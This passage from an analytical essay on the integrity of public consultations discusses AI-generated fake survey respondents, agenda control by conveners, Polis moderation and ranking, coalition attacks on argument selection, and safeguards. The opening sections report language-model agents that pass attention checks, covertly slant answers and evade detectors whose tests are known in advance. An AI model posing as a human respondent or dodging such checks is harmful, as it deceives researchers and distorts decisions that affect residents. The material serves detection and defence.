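Language models can now produce convincing fake participants. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. When given one extra instruction, it favoured a chosen party in its answers but still reported its character's own party membership.

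Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. The numbers needed were small partly because the race was close, but public decisions can be just as close.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that a program's ability to complete a survey from a supplied link does not show that it can join a survey company's panel, build up a believable history and escape notice for months. They also want researchers to treat it as a separate problem when people use a chatbot to help with their own answers. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a survey company, and another used to advise it. The distinction between completing a survey and joining a panel is still useful, but it gives little reassurance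 to a council that publishes an open link, because respondents don't have to join a panel.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common automated respondents are. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person, and kept five that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance, and people who paste in answers can also fail the tests.

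A study funded by Prolific found much lower rates. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objects that outside researchers can't examine Prolific's detection tool. The two studies used different tests, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but Mechanical Turk had by far the highest rate in both.

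Many false respondents are human. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk workers' ID numbers. It also reports that some apparent bots were people in other countries who knew little English and wanted the fee.

A convener's chance of detecting an automated respondent depends on what the convener can observe. The most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' study looked at how respondents typed. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors did little better than chance when an AI agent completed the whole survey. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers helped somewhat. Given one automated and one human respondent, this method would rate the automated one as more suspicious about 75% of the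 time, up from 61%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

One agent in Zhang and colleagues' study evaded every test it faced because its designer knew the tests in advance. Zhang and colleagues consider such agents an unlikely threat, since this one cost $6.23 to run and the survey paid $1. That loss would deter someone who wants the fee, but someone who wants to change a public decision might be willing to pay $6 per response.

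In a process with several rounds, false answers can also influence the real participants. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* (Gurr, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes the first round of a three-round Delphi survey in Western Australia. The team expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the team suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. Some of the suspect responses came from local internet addresses and gave correct postcodes.

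The motive was probably the $20 voucher that the team had offered for completing all three rounds, to reduce dropout. The team closed the survey, and two researchers sorted the responses by hand, with a third settling disagreements. If they had not noticed, the first 32 people would have supplied about 1% of the answers summarised for the second round, and genuine participants might then have shifted their opinions towards answers generated by a program.

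### How the order of votes decides the winner

Conveners can change a result even when every participant is real and honest. They can do this through *agenda control*, the power to decide which options people consider, in what order and by what steps.

In an earlier example, three residents ranked the shares for prevention 0–30–60, 30–60–0 and 60–0–30, so each option lost to one of the others by two votes to one. Suppose the convener holds a vote between two of the options, then a second vote between the winner and the third.

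| First vote | Second vote | Winner | Winner if everyone plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 beats 30 | 60 beats 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 30 beats 60 | 0 beats 30 | 0% | 60% |
| 60 beats 0 | 30 beats 60 | 30% | 0% |

If everyone votes honestly, the option that enters last always wins, so a convener who knows the rankings can pick any result. If the residents plan ahead, the convener can still decide the winner but has to choose a different order. In the first row, the residents can work out that 0 would later lose to 60, while 30 would beat 60. The first vote is effectively a choice between 60 and 30, and two of the residents prefer 30.

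The voting order stops mattering when one option beats all the others, as 30% does in the group of five with single-peaked preferences. A discussion that leads people to see the options along one common line can therefore prevent the convener from using the order to change the result. But the convener still chooses which options are on the list, and can stop 30% from winning by leaving it off.

### What conveners and developers decide on Polis

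In an online consultation, agenda control is less visible because nobody announces a sequence of votes. On Polis, the convener writes the first statements and decides which later ones to accept, and the platform's developers decide which ones each person sees. Gelauff examined these choices using nearly 6.9 million votes from the 119 conversations, most of which had at least 100 participants. The data came from online searches, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the conversations, so the percentages may not be typical of all Polis users.

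The convener's opening statements are called seeds. The median convener wrote 23, and seeds made up 17.6% of statements by the end of the median conversation, though the share reached 77% in one. A majority agreed with 70% of the seeds, compared with 84% of participants' statements. So conveners did not generally fill conversations with statements that everybody would accept. Seeds can still narrow a discussion by leaving a subject out, which agreement rates don't measure.

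In 61% of the conversations, the convener added statements after voting had begun. Nearly 10% of these additions closely resembled something a participant had already written, while only 0.2% resembled something a participant wrote afterwards. Polis doesn't let conveners edit statements, so some conveners probably rejected the original and submitted a reworded version. The new version may only correct a spelling mistake, but votes on the original no longer count when Polis sorts participants into opinion groups.

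Conveners also rejected nearly half of the statements that participants submitted across all the conversations, although a few large conversations account for much of this. About half of the conveners whose settings are known used strict moderation, which hides each new statement until the convener approves it. Polis doesn't notify participants whether the convener accepted their statement.

Gelauff examined what conveners were removing by looking at 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes from other participants. These statements drew 9 percentage points less agreement than others in the same conversations. Most of the difference came from participants passing more often, and the small increase in disagreement was not significant. This suggests that conveners mainly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than controversial ones. But conveners rejected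 roughly 17,000 statements in total, and the test excludes those with fewer than ten votes. An average across many conversations would also hide a single convener who removed criticism.

Once the convener has accepted a statement, the software determines how often to show it. A statement's priority rises with the share of people who agree with it and falls with the share who pass. Suppose two statements have ten votes each and separate the groups equally well. If everyone agrees with the first and everyone disagrees with the second, the formula gives the first 121 times the weight of the second. With 30 votes each, the ratio is 961. New statements get a temporary boost, but a few early passes can keep a statement from being shown for a long time.

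This matters most when there are too many statements to read. In conversations with few available statements, the median participant voted on 93% of them. In open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on only 15%, so the software chose a small sample for each person. An objection may then get few votes because the formula rarely showed it rather than because few people shared it.

The software also restricts the final report by always looking for two to five groups, so it isn't designed to find that everybody belongs to a single group. It reported exactly two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had the number of groups. The software updates the groups repeatedly during a conversation, starting each time from the previous result, but it exports only the final state. As a result, Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the votes.

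Gelauff also regrouped the final votes without using the earlier results as a starting point. The number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new number is more correct, but the difference can affect which statements count as bridging. Suppose 70 of the 100 people in one group agree with a statement. If a new calculation splits them into groups of 70 and 30, 65 people in the larger group might agree but only 5 in the smaller one. The statement would then appear as common ground in the first report but as disputed in the second.

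### Steering without intent

Some of this steering was accidental. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave all Polis statements about the same priority, so participants saw a different selection from the one the developers intended. Conveners who used Polis during that period may never have known about the bug. It is less clear whether a convener who changes a result unintentionally has manipulated anyone.

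Most of the definitions of manipulation in the previous section concern influence on a person. Agenda control need not influence anyone in that sense. The three residents keep their rankings whatever the order of the votes, but the order changes the result that the convener reports as theirs. Under a definition that requires a deliberate act, neither a convener who picks an order carelessly nor a developer who writes a bug would count as manipulating the result.

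A good reason to require intent is that somebody has to choose the first question and the list of options in every process. If any choice that affects the result counted as manipulation, every convener would be a manipulator and the accusation would lose its meaning. It would also be unfair to treat a council officer who wrote 23 seeds in good faith like one who left out hospital closures on purpose.

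However, harm doesn't depend on intent. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) say that people who send AI agents to answer surveys just want to earn a few dollars, yet their agents corrupt information that governments rely on. An accidental bias in a consultation can mislead a council as much as a deliberate one. Intent is also hard to prove, because a convener with a motive can usually give an innocent reason for rejecting a statement.

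A convener's knowledge may be a better test of manipulation than their intent. A convener who didn't know that the order mattered has made a mistake, but one who finds out and still presents the result as the residents' choice is misleading people, even if they never planned to favour 60%. Gelauff's findings make it harder for conveners who read them to claim they didn't know how Polis selects statements and forms groups.

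The result is no more informative when nobody manipulates the order of the votes. Suppose the convener picks the order of the three votes by lot and 60% wins. The procedure was fair to all three options, but two of the three residents would still rather have 30%, and a different draw would have given it to them.

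## Safeguards for the whole process

Most safeguards, such as drawing the voting order by lot, address only one kind of failure. Some make another kind worse, so a convener needs several.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | One person reports several times | Some real residents can't or won't pass the check |
| Random selection | Organised groups volunteer in large numbers | Recruitment is slow, and many people decline |
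| Private answers | People conform | Nobody can hold a person to what they said |
| Delayed interim results | People aim their reports at the running total | Participants learn less from one another |
| Random wordings and drafts | The convener's text shapes the answers | The test needs a large group |
| Correction of predicted views | A program misjudges what someone wants | Few people bother to correct it |
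| Separate drafters and evaluators | Drafters approve their own work | The convener needs a second team or model |
| Published data and analysis | Errors and hidden choices go unnoticed | Participants lose some privacy |
| Small groups combined in stages | Nobody can check a summary of a thousand opinions | Scattered minorities can disappear |
| Final ratification | Participants don't recognise the result as theirs | It adds another round, and more people drop out |

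### Choosing and checking participants

Random selection limits organised groups because their members can't join unless they are invited. Suppose 5% of residents belong to a campaign and a council draws a panel of 41, the size of Camden's. If everyone invited accepts, the campaign can expect two seats, and its chance of getting a quarter of the panel is below one in 100,000. But if every invited campaigner accepts and only one in ten of the other invited residents does, the campaign can expect about a third of the seats. Balancing the panel by age and sex doesn't correct this, since campaigners may be typical in both respects.

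Identity checks matter most in open consultations, where two extra accounts were enough to move the median health budget from 30% to 40%. But they can also distort a result by keeping real people out. Suppose 500 residents vote on a new clinic, 260 for and 240 against. Thirty fake accounts voting against would defeat it. If a check blocked the fakes but deterred 50 residents, 40 of them supporters, the clinic would still lose, by 230 to 220. The convener can reduce this risk by offering several ways to pass the check, such as a code sent by post or a visit to a library, and by comparing the people who give up at the check with the local population.

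### Private answers, delays and random versions

Private answers reduce the pressure to conform. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may also be more open when they deal only with a mediator, because no other participant can judge them. Withholding interim results makes it harder for people to misreport their preferences strategically, but it also hides what others think. A reasonable compromise is to share people's reasons during a round and release the totals only after it closes.

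Testing different wordings or drafts on random halves of a group works poorly when the group is small. If individual answers typically vary by 20 points, chance alone will often produce a gap of up to 4 points between the halves with 200 people in each, and up to 12 points with 20 in each. A panel of 40 could therefore miss a wording effect of 10 points. The council would do better to test its wordings on a larger sample before the panel meets.

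### Coalitions and the choice of arguments

When people submit thousands of arguments, each participant reads only a few, and whoever selects them has a good deal of power. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, tested whether a simple published rule could make the selection and withstand a coalition. They simulated 1,000 voters taking turns. Each saw up to 20 arguments for a proposal and 20 against, then voted. Voters could cite an argument they had seen or write a new one, and could link their argument to others that it supported or rebutted. The rule ranked arguments as follows:

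score = votes citing the argument + *α* × votes citing the arguments it supports + *β* × votes citing the arguments it rebuts

With *β* at 0.5, an argument cited by 31 voters that rebuts one cited by 9 scores 35.5. One version of the rule counts every link in full, while the other gives more weight to links that more people have made.

The coalition's most damaging strategy was to repeat the same two reasons in a new argument at every turn and link each new argument to the most cited ones. The table shows, for each side, the average share of its reasons that appeared in a voter's selection.

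| Coalition's share of voters | Links weighted by number of people | Every link counts in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 81% |
| 5% | 71% | 59% |
| 10% | 61% | 43% |
| 15% | 52% | 34% |
| 20% | 44% | 27% |
| 25% | 37% | 22% |

The article's abstract reports a milder collapse, to 44% and 34%, but the detailed results for the largest coalition are the ones shown here.

Counting the people behind each link helped considerably, but against a 25% coalition a purely random selection did even better, covering 44% of the reasons. However, the rule ordered the arguments better. Its first five covered 32% of the reasons, compared with 19% for the random selection, so it would serve people who stop reading early. The damage was also more one-sided than the averages show. With a 15% coalition, 58% of voters saw fewer than half the reasons on at least one side, up from 12% without a coalition.

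Most of the harm came from repetition rather than volume. A 25% coalition that wrote just as much but varied its reasons left coverage at 75%. Closer coordination also made the coalition less harmful. When members worked in groups of 50 to add weight to the same links, coverage was 76%, because they produced far fewer repeated arguments.

Syed and colleagues also tested delay by updating the scores after every 200 votes instead of every vote. This raised coverage from 71% to 72% against one attack by a 10% coalition, and made no meaningful difference without a coalition. The simulated voters didn't look at running totals and change their votes, so the test didn't evaluate the main reason for withholding interim results.

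The simulation measures what people would see, not how they would vote. Its voters never change their minds or get bored, and they vote only once. It can't show how likely a 25% coalition is, or whether the rule disadvantages minorities whose arguments attract few citations. It also assumes perfect identity checks, and Syed and colleagues say all their results on coalitions would not hold without them. They suggest that participants could vouch for one another's identity, but haven't tested this in these experiments.

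Even without a coalition, early voters saw fewer reasons because others had not yet written them. A convener could avoid this by collecting arguments before anyone votes and merging near-copies. This would also weaken the repetition attack, but whoever merges the arguments would need supervision too.

### Correcting a predicted view

Some models predict how people would answer questions they haven't been asked or have skipped. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support a proposal, and a model predicts 82 residents' positions correctly. It will report 42% support if all 18 mistakes are about supporters, and 78% if they are all about opponents. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) found that models of similar accuracy can differ substantially in how well they preserve a group's pattern of agreement and conflict. A convener who knows only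 a model's accuracy therefore can't tell whether the group result is right.

There is little evidence that letting people correct the predictions helps. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews people by voice and predicts their support for policies such as a $30 minimum wage, with an average accuracy of 82%. In an experiment with 181 people, some saw a chart of the interviewees' predicted positions and could listen to their stories. Those who had been interviewed themselves also saw their own position, with a button to dispute it. The chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not been interviewed, but by only about 0.18 among those who had and so could dispute a prediction. The experiment didn't test the button separately.

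The study also gives a reason to doubt that trust is a good measure of success. The researchers made every decision go against the participant and chose which interviewees to display so that the chart matched the decision. Participants trusted these staged decisions more when they saw the chart.

Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants how a mediator expects them to rank its drafts, so that they can correct the prediction before the mediator picks a winner. They also suggest that the mediator ask a question when it is unsure. Nobody has yet tested whether this produces better group statements. An optional correction button is unlikely to be enough, since few users of Low and colleagues' platform ever corrected their proxies. It would be safer to count a prediction only after the person confirms it. The convener should also ask for the person's own answer before showing the prediction,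 as Fulay and colleagues did, so that the prediction can't influence the answer.

### Separating roles and combining groups

People who write a draft and also help choose the winner may favour their own work. Low and colleagues expected this to be a weakness of their platform, where proxies do both. They compared its method with nine others on ten deliberations, and two language models judged which statements represented each user better. Against a statement written by a single model, the platform's statements won 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other. When a central model wrote the candidates and the proxies only ranked them, the chosen statements won 14% to 36%.

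This evidence against separating the roles is not strong, because the platform's statements had developed over weeks, whereas the alternatives came from a single round, and no users rated the results. The same study gives a better reason to keep the evaluator separate from the drafter. In early tests with a GPT model as judge, win rates changed considerably depending on whether a GPT or a Gemini model had written the drafts. Low and colleagues then switched to two judges that had written none of the statements. For a public decision, the participants are the most suitable evaluators.

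Combining small groups in stages makes a large process easier to check, because a resident can tell whether a statement reflects ten opinions but not whether it reflects a thousand. Tessler and colleagues' plan is appealing for this reason. It would merge statements from 100 tables of ten people into ten clusters and then into one text.

Stages can also give a small group control. If each stage adopted the majority view, six people at a table could decide its statement, six tables could decide their cluster's, and six clusters could decide the final text. With the right seating, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people could overrule the other 784. Random seating makes this extremely unlikely, so the convener should draw the tables by lot. To protect scattered minorities, each table could pass on its objections along with the number of people who hold them. If one person at every table objected, all 100 would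 then be counted at the end instead of disappearing at the first stage.

### Secrecy and transparency

Publishing the data lets outsiders find mistakes that the convener missed. A list of final votes isn't always enough, because Gelauff could not reproduce Polis's reported groups from an export that left out earlier states. A useful record includes each version of the question and draft, the settings, the rejected statements and the code. It should also show what each person saw. The simulator in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026) saves the list of arguments shown to each voter before the vote, and a real platform could do the same.

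Using a rule simple enough to publish and check may reduce quality only slightly. Without a coalition, Syed and colleagues' rule covered 81% of the reasons, compared with 84% for a selector that could read the reason labels. However, attackers can also read a published rule and design their attack around it.

The harder conflict is with privacy. In a panel of five, removing names doesn't hide much, because anyone who knows that one member campaigns for prevention can guess who reported 60%. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes linking each clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it, but warns that this may discourage people from speaking frankly about sensitive subjects. It suggests letting participants consent to different levels of visibility and deleting unnecessary data afterwards.

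A convener could also give each person a private code for finding their own report in an anonymous public list. But the code would let them prove to an employer or a briber what they reported. For small panels, it is probably better to publish the result and the method and let an independent auditor check the individual reports.

### Final ratification

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* sets out a three-step ratification scheme. A random subset of participants reviews the text, the organisers revise it using their feedback, and the whole group votes on whether to endorse it. The vote counts only if enough people take part. Before ratification, participants can challenge any clause that misrepresents them, normally up to three times per round, and can ask for two or three alternative wordings. Facilitators can veto a text if they record their reasons, and participants can force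 a reconsideration if, for example, 20% of them ask for one.

In the article's example, 12 of 200 participants want better access for disabled people. Under the proposed formula, each member of a minority this small gets almost five challenges instead of three. But a reconsideration needs 40 people, so the 12 would have to persuade 28 others.

The whole scheme is untested. The article doesn't specify how large the reviewing subset or the minimum turnout should be. It proposes an experiment with about 750 people, at an estimated cost of $11,000 to $15,000, that would compare the full system against human facilitation, a mediator without these controls, and versions lacking either the links to sources or the right to challenge. No version would remove only the final ratification vote, so the experiment couldn't show whether that vote helps.

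A final vote lets participants reject a text they don't recognise, but it offers no protection against influence that has already made them like the text, just as OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic update. Participants may also approve a text that is too vague to act on. In Low and colleagues' comparison, the most representative statements scored only 1.5 to 2.2 out of 5 for how ready they were to put into practice. If officials add the details after the vote, the text that takes effect isn't the one participants endorsed, so the details should be settled before the vote.

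### Inconsistent answers and equal voice

Removing people who contradict themselves might reduce noise, but it also takes away their vote. In the health budget, one person's move from 60% to 45% didn't affect the median, but removing that person would lower it from 30% to 25%. Consistency scores can also fail to distinguish unreliable answers from an unusual point of view, as in Ghafouri and colleagues' test.

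When a person's answers are doubtful, it is fairer to ask them again and let them choose which answer counts. If that isn't possible, the convener can publish the result with and without the doubtful answers, identifying them by a rule fixed before seeing the answers. Removing fake accounts, by contrast, protects everyone else's vote. Mistakes will still happen, so *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends telling participants how the filters work and giving them a way to appeal. There is little evidence on whether any of these approaches leads to better public decisions.

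### Willingness to join deliberation run by AI

Random selection also fails if the method deters some people from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each respondent read descriptions of six deliberation tasks, such as summarising comments or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. Interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, a small effect given an average answer of about 4 and a standard deviation of about 2. Respondents also expected AI-run deliberation to be of lower quality.

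The penalty was concentrated among people who saw few benefits or many risks in AI, and people with favourable views showed little or none. A panel run by AI could therefore end up with too few AI sceptics, even if it matches the population in age and education. People were particularly wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, which is much of a mediator's job, but they rated AI about as highly as humans for fact-checking.

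The study measured reactions to short descriptions, not whether people would accept a real invitation, and attitudes may have changed since early 2025. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments liked its statements, but they had already agreed to take part. To limit the problem, a convener can offer a human facilitator as an alternative and ask people who decline whether AI was a reason.

### A protocol for the health budget

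The five-person panel is too small to represent a borough or to test wordings, but it can still follow a short protocol:

1. The council draws names by lot, offers several ways to prove identity and publishes how many people declined. It announces in advance that the median will set the budget.
2. Each panellist privately reports an ideal share to an independent auditor. The reports are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60%, and nobody sees them or the median yet.
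3. The panel gathers arguments before discussing them. Panellists give evidence for factual claims, but their figures stay secret.
4. Each panellist privately reports again. The person at 60% now says 45%, so the auditor asks whether new information, a change of priorities, pressure or a slip explains the move, and which figure should count. The auditor keeps both.
5. If the council uses a program to predict views, each person sees the prediction only after answering, and only the confirmed answer counts.
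6. The auditor announces the median, 30%. Someone who took no part in the drafting checks the written explanation against the arguments.
7. The panellists vote privately on whether the text describes the result and their reasons accurately. One objection, which is 20% of the panel, sends it back for a single revision. If somebody still objects, the council publishes the objection with the text.
8. The council publishes the rule, the materials and every draft. The auditor confirms the calculation and later deletes the individual reports.

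In step 7, panellists vote on whether the text is accurate, not on the 30% figure. If they could reject the figure, the person who wants 60% could refuse to ratify anything lower, and the median would no longer protect the others from strategic behaviour.
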